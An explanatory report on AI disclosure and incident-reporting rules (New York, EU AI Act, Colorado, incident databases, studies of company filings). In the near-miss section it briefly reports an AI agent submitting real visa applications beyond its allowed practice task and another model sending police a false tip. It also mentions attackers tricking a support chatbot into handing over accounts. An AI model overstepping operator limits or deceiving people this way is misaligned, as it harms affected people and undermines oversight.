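The state legislature went further in June 2026, when it passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would apply to businesses operating in New York that have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. By March 1 each year, they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired, and how many had their hours raised or cut, "due in whole or in part" to the company's use of AI. They would also report positions left unfilled because of AI, the tasks AI performs and any human oversight. *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, adds that they would have to report how often and for how long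 they use AI. The labor department would publish totals by sector, region and size of business, according to the CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*. Companies that fail to report could face fines of up to $500 a day, after a 90-day period to correct the failure.

An earlier version of the bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because it was unclear where the money would go. Removing it should also make companies' answers more honest, since they would have had to pay for every job loss they attributed to AI.

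Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) was published. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. She has signed several AI transparency measures, but in November she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate output, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). If she signs the current bill, the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027.

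US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on layoffs, hiring and unfilled positions attributable to AI. It had not become law by July 2026, when National Law Review wrote that New York's act would be the first requirement of its kind in the country.

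### Can an employer say that AI caused a job loss?

It is sometimes obvious that AI replaced workers, such as when a company installs a chatbot and closes its customer service desk the same month. But David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright, and that employers' reports would therefore be inconsistent.

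Employers' reports of AI-related job losses could be inconsistent. For example, say a claims department has 100 employees who each handle 100 cases a month. The company gives them an AI tool that raises this to 125. In the same year, a recession cuts the department's caseload from 10,000 a month to 9,000. The department now needs only 72 people (9,000 ÷ 125), so 28 lose their jobs. Without the tool it would have needed 90, and without the recession it would have needed 80.

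| How the employer counts | Jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|
| Only jobs that AI took over completely | 0 |
| The difference the tool made, given the recession (90 − 72) | 18 |
| The difference the tool would have made without a recession (100 − 80) | 20 |
| Every job in a cut to which AI contributed | 28 |

All four answers are defensible. The wording of New York's act, "in whole or in part", supports 28, while an employer worried about its reputation would prefer zero. Even with a precise definition, the employer would have to estimate how many people it would have needed without AI, and after a few years nobody will remember how the work was done without it. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns that adding up such estimates could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions".

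Some job losses would not appear in any employer's report. Suppose a retailer replaces an outside call center with a chatbot and lets the contract lapse. The retailer has dismissed nobody, and although the call center lays off 200 people, it may truthfully report that none of them lost their jobs because of its own use of AI.

Employers could instead report what they can count, without having to explain why employees left. For each main occupation, they could give the number of employees at the start and end of the year, along with hires, departures and hours worked. They could also report which tasks they had handed to AI, in which month, and how much of that work AI now does. The claims department would report 100 employees in January, 72 in December, and an AI tool that began drafting decisions in April.

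Researchers could then compare a claims department that uses the tool with others that faced the same recession without it. If those without the tool shrank by 10% and those with it shrank by 28%, AI would be a likely reason for the difference. This wouldn't be certain, because companies already planning cuts may be the most eager to buy AI. Frazier suggests that New York work with AI labs to get more timely information about AI use. That could help with the dates and volumes, but the labs don't know how many people their customers employ.

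## Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike New York's hiring rules, which cover employers in one city, the European Union's AI Act covers organizations of every kind that use AI in their work. It is the broadest law to address deployers by name. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers even an American company with no European office if people use its system's output in the EU. The Act exempts personal, military and national security uses.

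Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of the decisions they influence. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, so deployers do not have to meet them yet. There is therefore no record of how well deployers comply or what regulators learn, so one can judge the duties only by their wording.

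### What deployers must do, and who hears about it

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text of most of the duties. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. None of these duties requires deployers to report to anyone. For example, an employer could have recruiters check every recommendation for a year without counting how often they disagreed with the system.

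Deployers must also monitor the system and, where relevant, pass what they learn to the developer. This should lead to correspondence like the Dublin hospital's with its vendor about the routing fault. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, if they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Six months may be too short for some uses. If an agency stops someone's benefit in January, that person could still be appealing in August, after the agency has deleted January's logs. The logs would also show how often the agency used the system, but the agency has to hand them over only if an authority asks.

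Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, deployers must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty is wider than New York City's law because it applies even if recruiters give the AI's score little weight, but it does not require a bias audit. People seriously harmed by a decision can also ask for an explanation, and the deployer must then describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to a table of deployers' duties from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

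| Duty | What the deployer discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, oversight, input data | Nothing | Nobody |
| Monitoring | Relevant findings | Developer |
| Logs | Records, if asked | Authority |
| Notice at work | That the employer will use the system | Workers and their representatives |
| Notice of decisions | That the system plays a part | Person affected |
| Explanation | The AI's role, if asked | Person affected |
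| Risks | The risk | Developer or distributor, and authority |
| Serious incidents | The incident | Developer, then importer or distributor and authority |
| Impact assessment | Results | Authority |
| Registration (public bodies only) | Deployer, system and purpose | EU database, which the public can generally search |
| Searches of recorded images for a person's identity | Annual report on use | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |

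These duties give the public very little information. People can look up which public bodies use which systems, but not how often they use them, how often staff overrule them or what has gone wrong. Deployers must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but these labels don't show how the organization uses AI overall.

The annual report in the last row is the only regular report on use. It covers systems that identify people after the event, for example from recorded video. Deployers may combine several deployments in one report and leave out sensitive police information. Article 26 does not specify which figures the report must contain, so a police force could probably comply by reporting far less detail than the Met publishes about its live cameras.

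### The impact assessment and the register

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how an AI system in one of the listed high-risk areas could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. Certain systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. According to Taylor Wessing, the assessment describes what the system is for, whom it affects, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if a risk becomes real, including how people can complain.

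Deployers must also state in the assessment how long and how often they intend to use the system. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring most deployers to report their volume of use. A city could truthfully write "monthly, for three years" whether it intended to score 2,000 people each month or 200,000. It must update the assessment if circumstances change, but it need not report afterwards how many people it scored.

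The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to publish them. The Commission's AI Office must write a template for the assessment, and could greatly improve the information by asking how many people the deployer expects the system to assess each year. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment or refer to it. That saves work, but an authority may receive an assessment that relies on references to a document it doesn't have.

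Equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents kept under the Act, and the authority must get them from the deployer if necessary. An equality body could therefore read a city's impact assessment, but a journalist or claimant has no such right under this provision.

Public bodies must also register themselves, the system and its purpose in an EU database. If they find that the system is not registered, they may not use it and must inform the developer or distributor. The database should resemble a shorter version of the US inventory. It will show the tasks for which public bodies use AI, but private deployers such as banks and most employers do not have to register their uses.

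The 2026 amendment did not change the registration requirements for public bodies. It shortened the registration entry by two items for developers who conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. These developers must still register the system, and they must also document their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

Deployers' high-risk duties depend on whether the developer concludes that its system is high-risk. If a developer decides, rightly or wrongly, that its fraud model isn't high-risk, a city that buys the model may skip the impact assessment and never register its use. In the United States, the agency using the AI decides whether the use is high-impact, and it has to list the use either way.

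### A benefits model that flags the wrong people

Suppose a city buys a high-risk model that scores 20,000 benefit claimants for signs of fraud. The city stops payments to 300 families with high scores. A caseworker then notices that nearly all of them are immigrants who receive money from relatives abroad, which the model has misclassified as undeclared wages.

Without that caseworker, the city might have missed the pattern, especially if it holds no data on ethnicity. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to process such sensitive data to look for bias if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards, but it does not require them to look for bias.

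The city must now decide whether it has a "serious incident". The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last of these is the most likely to apply here, if the flags amount to unlawful discrimination.

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025. The Commission had planned to issue a final version before August 2026 but appears not to have done so by early December. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a high threshold for reporting breaches of rights, which must significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter on a large scale. Losing the money for rent and food is surely significant,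 but it is much less clear whether 300 families count as a "large scale", and the city's lawyers would have some incentive to decide that they don't.

If the city does decide that this is a serious incident, the steps under the Act and the draft guidance are as follows.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of identifying the incident | City | Tells the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
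| If the developer has not answered within 24 hours | City | Takes over the developer's reporting duties |
| Once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most | Developer | Reports to the authority |
| Within seven days of a notification | Authority | Takes appropriate measures |

The Act requires the city to act "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The authority must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, so the equality body should hear about the 300 families.

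The Act itself sets the developer's 15-day limit. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the 15 days run from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If they run from when the city becomes aware, a city that waits ten days to tell the developer leaves it only five. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025) gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for a "widespread infringement". The two-day limit could apply if the same model had harmed people in several EU countries.

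Since the 2026 amendment, some developers report to the AI Office instead of the national authority. The company would do so if it had built the fraud model on its own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office would then have to promptly pass the information to the national authority where the company is based. The city would still deal with its own national authority.

Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a developer who wants to correct the model must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for the cause. This rule is sensible because investigators might be unable to reproduce the mistake if the developer had already retrained the model.

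Even if the city decides that 300 families are too few for a serious incident, the authority should still hear about the problem. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the developer or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", and must stop using the system. But this duty refers to risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the city had fed the model bank records in breach of those instructions, its lawyers could argue that the duty did not apply.

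*The Law of Stop* found binding rules on when to stop an AI system in only seven of 40 governance instruments, and none of the 40 fully explained when operation may resume. Article 26 doesn't specify when the city may switch the model back on.

Article 26 does not require the city to tell the families or the public that it has found an error, though other laws might. The city should already have told the families that AI plays a part in decisions about them, and it must explain the AI's role if they ask. It would presumably have to restore the payments, but if it did so quietly, the case might never appear in a public incident database.

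### Why tell the developer first?

Informing the developer before the authority gives the developer, whose reputation and sales are at stake, the first chance to influence how the city sees the event. It might suggest that the fault lies in the city's data, or that 300 families are too few to count as large scale. A city that depends on the developer for support may find this persuasive. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could change it before anyone else examines it, though this would break the rule on preserving evidence.

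The order also makes sense because the city sees only that the wrong families lost their payments, while the developer may be able to tell within an hour whether the cause is the model or the way the city installed it. If the cause is the model, the developer can warn every other city that uses it. The developer must also prepare the formal report, so it needs to know about the incident as early as possible.

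Under the draft guidance's interpretation of the Act, the developer hears of an incident only hours before the authority does. That is a big improvement on the six weeks or so that the FDA may wait to hear of an injury involving a medical device. A European authority should receive separate accounts from the deployer and the developer, so it can notice if the developer's never arrives or contradicts the deployer's.

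Still, requiring deployers to report serious incidents to the developer first seems unnecessary. Under the same paragraph of the Act, deployers must report risks that have not yet caused a serious incident to both the developer and the authority, in no set order. Lawmakers could do the same for serious incidents without losing any benefit, because the developer would still hear just as soon. Meanwhile, a regulator seems very unlikely to punish a city for sending one email to both.

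### The postponement

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the amendment the first formal set of changes to the Act since its adoption in 2024.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
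| Safety components of regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems meant for public authorities and already in service when the duties begin | | August 2, 2030 |

If the city in the example starts using its fraud model before December 2, 2027, it therefore has until August 2030 to comply. Private organizations may have even longer. For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly. Developers can keep selling copies of an unchanged model under this exemption, so an employer could buy an old CV-sorting program in 2029 without the Act requiring it to tell applicants about the program. Software usually changes often, so such cases may be uncommon, but the exemption gives developers a reason to avoid calling a change significant.

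The EU's lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. These are better reasons for delaying developers' duties than deployers'. A city does need the developer's instructions before it can follow them, and an authority to report to, but it can tell claimants that it uses AI without any technical standard. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The Commission could use them to explain what good monitoring looks like and to recommend counting overrides.

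The postponement does not cover Article 73, which requires developers to report serious incidents, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. This probably has little effect for now, because the article concerns high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado has also scaled back its AI rules, but its deployers will have duties sooner. On May 14, 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

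Colorado's new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining duties are mainly notice, recordkeeping and human review. CFO Dive reports that employers must tell people when they use AI tools for decisions such as hiring and pay, and must describe the tool's role to anyone who receives an unfavorable decision. In the EU, by contrast, a rejected applicant has to ask for an explanation. Colorado's attorney general must settle the details of these disclosures by the day the law takes effect.

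"Materially influence" seems a broader test than the US government's "principal basis", though employers will no doubt dispute what counts as material. A rejected applicant in Denver should learn that software played a part in the decision, but the notice need not include how many other applicants the software helped reject or how often a recruiter overruled it.

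## Incident databases and company filings

The notices and incident reports that these laws require mostly go to the people affected or to an authority. The public learns about AI failures largely from journalists, and three public databases collect their stories. Companies listed on a stock exchange must also publicly warn investors about serious risks. In November 2026, researchers compared the databases with these warnings and found that they often describe different harms.

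### Where the incidents come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, and editors review submissions before publishing them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined both collections as of May 2024 and found that few people submit reports. The AI Incident Database then had 657 incidents, and four named people had submitted about half of them. One of the four, Daniel Atherton, is now a co-author of the database's editorial guide.

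The databases are also narrow in the news sources, countries and industries they cover. The Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times were the most common sources of the AI Incident Database's reports, and the United States accounted for 47% of the incidents in AIAAIC. Agarwal and Nene note that both collections cover consumer products much better than telecommunications or electricity supply. If an AI system misroutes emergency calls in a country with few English-language reporters, neither database is likely to record it.

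The OECD's monitor collects events from the news automatically instead of relying on volunteers. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. If the models classify articles about one event differently, the event gets the most common classification. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. It adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running scandal could be listed more than once.

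The three collections also differ in what they include. AIAAIC includes controversies, such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene think would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses but requires that something happened. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after the database's launch, its review queue had a backlog of "issues" that did not meet this requirement. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors that the database records public allegations and does not independently judge every claim.

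### Precedents, but no rates

The databases are good at showing what can go wrong. A single well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible, and a bank about to buy a chatbot can look up how other companies' chatbots have failed. Researchers can also use the databases to study patterns that no single deployer would see. *Safe by Benchmark* examines 1,331 incidents involving children, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles to classify how organizations respond after an incident.

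The entries are less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which the AI Incident Database attributed to "distributional bias". That label would not help an engineer prevent it from happening again. The developer and the deployer can collect logs that would help, but they usually keep them private.

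The databases can't show how often AI causes harm or whether it is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database listed 657 incidents in May 2024, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* puts the total at 1,200 in October 2025. But by then many more people were using AI, and many more journalists were writing about it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that press attention can also make the count too low, because reporters may lose interest in failures that have become routine. For example, a tenth wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match may get less coverage than the first, or none, even though it is more worrying.

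Incident databases are especially likely to miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. None of its 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account, because they all reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

Mengesha and colleagues treat a database's total as a lower bound, since the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than what people have recorded. This is sensible, but the entries still need checking because some may not describe actual harm. Of the 12 entries for 2025 that matched their search for chatbots encouraging self-harm, three described safety tests in which researchers had provoked the bad answers themselves.

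Shares of coverage can mislead as easily as totals. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Suppose health stories rise from 50 out of 500 one year to 80 out of 1,000 the next. Their share falls from 10% to 8%, even though their number grows by 60%. A health regulator who looked only at the share might reduce scrutiny while the number of stories was rising.

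### What a pilot gets for reporting a mistake

People in aviation learn from mistakes that journalists would never hear about. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report unsafe events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funds the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licenses, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

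The FAA also may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who files a report within ten days of breaking a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

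The neutral recipient seems to have been essential. The FAA first tried to run the program itself, in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them, and NASA took over the following year. It also helps that pilots usually know at once when something has gone wrong, and that a warning can reach other crews who fly the same route or aircraft.

Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which credits decades of improvements to safety systems and training. Confidential reporting explains only part of that decline. Voluntary reports also can't measure it, because the fatality rate depends on compulsory accident investigations and airlines' traffic figures. Unlike aviation, the AI databases have no confidential channel for reporting near misses and no reliable denominator for calculating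 a death rate.

Sidhu and colleagues find that no near-miss system for AI is in wide use, although some hospitals send reports of AI errors to confidential bodies. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published voluntary guidance that creates channels for reporting near misses in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's main concept, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that compromise the limits its operator set. For example, one Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

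The guidance is for organizations that train and test such agents. An insurer whose AI claims agent does something similar during ordinary business would have to find another way to report it.

Hoefer also points out that a candid report, which says what failed and what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. The aviation system addresses this problem with a waiver that protects a pilot who made a single mistake. A waiver would be harder to apply to AI because a company could use it to shield a careless policy, so legislators would have to limit it to prompt reports of unintentional events.

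Even "prompt" reporting is hard to define. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic noticed only in late September. The company told the police in early October, and they complained about the delay of about two months. A deadline that ran from the day of the event would have passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, but one that ran from the day of discovery would give the most time to companies that rarely check their logs. A good report should therefore give both the date of the event and the date of discovery.

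### Which questions only a deployer can answer

Several organizations have proposed a standard form for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's draft with proposals from the OECD and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. All three cover when and why the incident happened, which system was involved and what harm it did. The Commission asks only for a likely cause at first and leaves the full explanation to later reports. The OECD and CSET ask for much more analysis from the start, and the OECD offers categories such as human error and overreliance on the system.

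The Commission's approach seems better for a first report, because an organization that has just discovered a problem rarely knows the cause. Sidhu and colleagues adopt it in their template. The reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, describes what the system did without trying to explain why, and can add details in follow-up reports.

Suppose a property company uses a language model to screen applicants for its apartments. For three weeks, the model rejects everyone whose income comes from disability benefits. The table shows how the company might answer some of the template's questions.

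| Question | Answer | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Large language model | Developer |
| Intended use | Summarizing documents | Developer |
| Actual use | Deciding which applicants to reject | Deployer |
| Autonomy and connected tools | Sent rejection emails without review | Deployer |
| Start date | March 3, when staff changed the instructions (known) | Deployer |
| Detection date | March 24, after a complaint (known) | Deployer |
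| People affected who did not use the system | 140 applicants (estimated) | Deployer |
| Organizational causes | Nobody had the job of checking rejections | Deployer |

Even a developer that could see the changed instructions on its own servers would not know that the company acted on the answers without checking them.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft form covers harm to users. The applicants never used the model themselves, so a company that followed the form literally could report that the incident affected only its two letting clerks. The OECD's version covers a much wider range of people.

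The template's impact questions cover how many people the incident affected, but not how many the system assessed. If the model screened 150 applicants in those three weeks, it rejected nearly everyone. If it screened 14,000, the 140 are 1% of applicants, and the same fault would have been much harder to notice. The company could add the total from its log in a minute.

### Matching 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings

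Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and update those descriptions each quarter. They can face liability for misleading statements, so these filings should be more careful than a press release. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused.

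The researchers merged the three public databases and removed duplicates and events without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI in at least one incident. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's next regular report mentioned that type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself. The researchers also checked whether earlier filings had already mentioned that type.

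Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned investors about harmful AI content before and after the incident, so it counts as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no such risk in that year's filing or the next.

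Most of the 9,001 incidents dropped out because they involved no SEC-registered company. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the event, which left 1,901.

| When the filings mentioned the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as a crash or a false answer, but in only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms. These harms damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

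Companies that had only used the AI had already mentioned the risk type in their filings in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had only supplied it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products. Investors would not learn from such a warning that a supplier can change the model without notice.

The coding looks fairly reliable. Agreement between the main model's labels and a human's, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. The two models agreed least about who had deployed the system, where kappa fell as low as 0.66 in one run, so the figures for deployers are less certain than the rest. Both models also come from the same company and could share some mistakes.

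A more serious limit is that even a vague warning can count as a match. Microsoft had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and this counted as a warning about its Bing chatbot inventing facts. When two models checked 94 of the matched incidents, each found that the filing described the right kind of harm in 89. But by the main model's count, 43 of those 89 descriptions were general statements about the company's AI or about a different system. The estimate that half of incidents were disclosed is therefore generous.

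The 2% for social harms, however, depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, filings covered 42% of social harms. A warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information in general, which seems too lenient. Even when any mention of any AI harm counted as coverage, filings still missed social harms more often than system failures.

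The sample is also lopsided, with five companies accounting for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI, which is privately owned, is missing, though the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because the databases draw their incidents from the news, the study misses any that the news didn't cover.

None of this shows that the companies broke the law. Apple's filings had already disclosed the risk type for only 12 of its 72 incidents, but at a company of its size, a failure can be terrible for one customer without affecting shareholders.

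### A stricter test for annual reports

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies listed in Britain. It counts a warning as *substantive* if the warning explains how the harm could come about and also gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" is not substantive because it only names a subject. A warning would qualify if it said that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

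The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had substantive warnings. Pure boilerplate was also uncommon. Most companies named a specific area of risk, such as cybersecurity, but didn't say how it might hurt them or what they were doing about it.

The 4.3% is probably somewhat too low, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received. A report with one excellent paragraph and two vague ones counts as vague. The judgments are also rough, because the researchers checked the model against one person's answers, which covered only large companies' reports. But these problems are too small to explain a tenfold gap.

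The test is also not very demanding. The company with the £5 million plan has not said how many people its three systems assess or how often they are wrong. Companies disclose even less about harm that has already happened. The model found possible cases in seven of the 9,821 reports, but the researchers read the passages and found that only four reports described real incidents.

The reports are more useful for showing which suppliers companies depend on. In 2025, 98 of them named Microsoft as an AI vendor, more than twice as many as named Google. If a fault in one supplier's model spread to its customers, a regulator could start with the companies that named that supplier. That list would be far from complete, because fewer than a fifth of the reports mentioned any vendor.

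### Whose losses count

A company's duty to disclose a fact usually depends on whether the fact is *material*, meaning it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Under *financial materiality*, the readers are investors and lenders, who want to know about the company's financial risks. Under *impact materiality*, a fact is material if it concerns significant effects on people, society or the environment. A rule that applies both tests uses *double materiality*.

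Suppose a bank with an annual profit of £5 billion uses fraud software that wrongly freezes 3,000 customers' accounts for a week. The bank pays each customer £200, or £600,000 in total, which is 0.012% of its profit. An investor would be right to ignore this, although for a customer who could not pay the rent that week, it may have mattered more than anything else the bank did that year.

Investors have a good case for leaving financially immaterial AI incidents out of annual reports. Describing every one would make it harder to find the few facts that could ruin the company. Investors can also argue that serious harm eventually reaches the accounts as fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so a test of financial materiality will capture it.

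The customer can reply that this happens only if somebody is able to make the company pay. The SEC study offers some support for that reply. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can often complain or sue, and filings covered a little under half of those incidents. When an algorithm deprives a country's independent newspapers of readers, no single reader has much of a claim, and filings almost never mention the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the companies' costs, so some of the harms missing from filings may have cost companies money without the companies disclosing it.

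European sustainability rules already require double materiality but have no standard for AI, so a company that considers its AI material has to devise its own disclosures or fit them under another topic. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) reviewed the formal reports of 50 large companies and found almost no numbers about AI's effects on people. Of the 25 companies outside the technology industry, 80% discussed the risk of breaking laws or incurring liability, while 20% discussed effects on workers.

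*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It suggests, for example, that a company disclose who on the board is responsible for AI, what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, how people can complain, and what its audits and incident reports show. It is meant to work with existing reporting standards and does not create new duties.

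That makes the draft easy to adopt, but it leaves the hardest choices to each company, such as which metrics are useful enough to publish. The draft's examples do not include how often a company uses a system or how often staff overrule it. The bank could follow the advice faithfully and describe its ethics committee at length without ever mentioning the frozen accounts. A bank can count the accounts it froze by mistake, even if many effects of AI are hard to express as numbers, as Partnership on AI reasonably argues.

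### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best evidence that reporting changes companies' behavior comes from mining. A 2010 US law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, and a 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues found that injuries then fell. The records were already public on a government website, so the filings contained no new facts. Putting the records in front of investors, under the company's own name, apparently made managers take them more seriously. In a smaller example from AI, an independent audit published the error rates of several companies' facial analysis systems for different groups, and the companies then narrowed the gaps.

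Allmendinger and colleagues describe discouraging evidence from cybersecurity. Companies' warnings about hackers once helped predict which of them would suffer a breach. After the SEC issued guidance on such warnings in 2011, companies began to include them whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less useful for identifying the companies most at risk.

Warnings about AI seem to be following the same pattern. Companies mostly added new warnings in the years after ChatGPT appeared, whether or not they had had an incident themselves. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the timing of the new warnings suggests that this was not because companies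 were learning rapidly from their own incidents.

Companies rarely made their existing warnings more specific after an incident, either. When a company had warned of the risk both before and after, 88% of the time it left the wording unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk. For instance, after hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, Meta added AI agents to its list of dangers but did not mention the attack.

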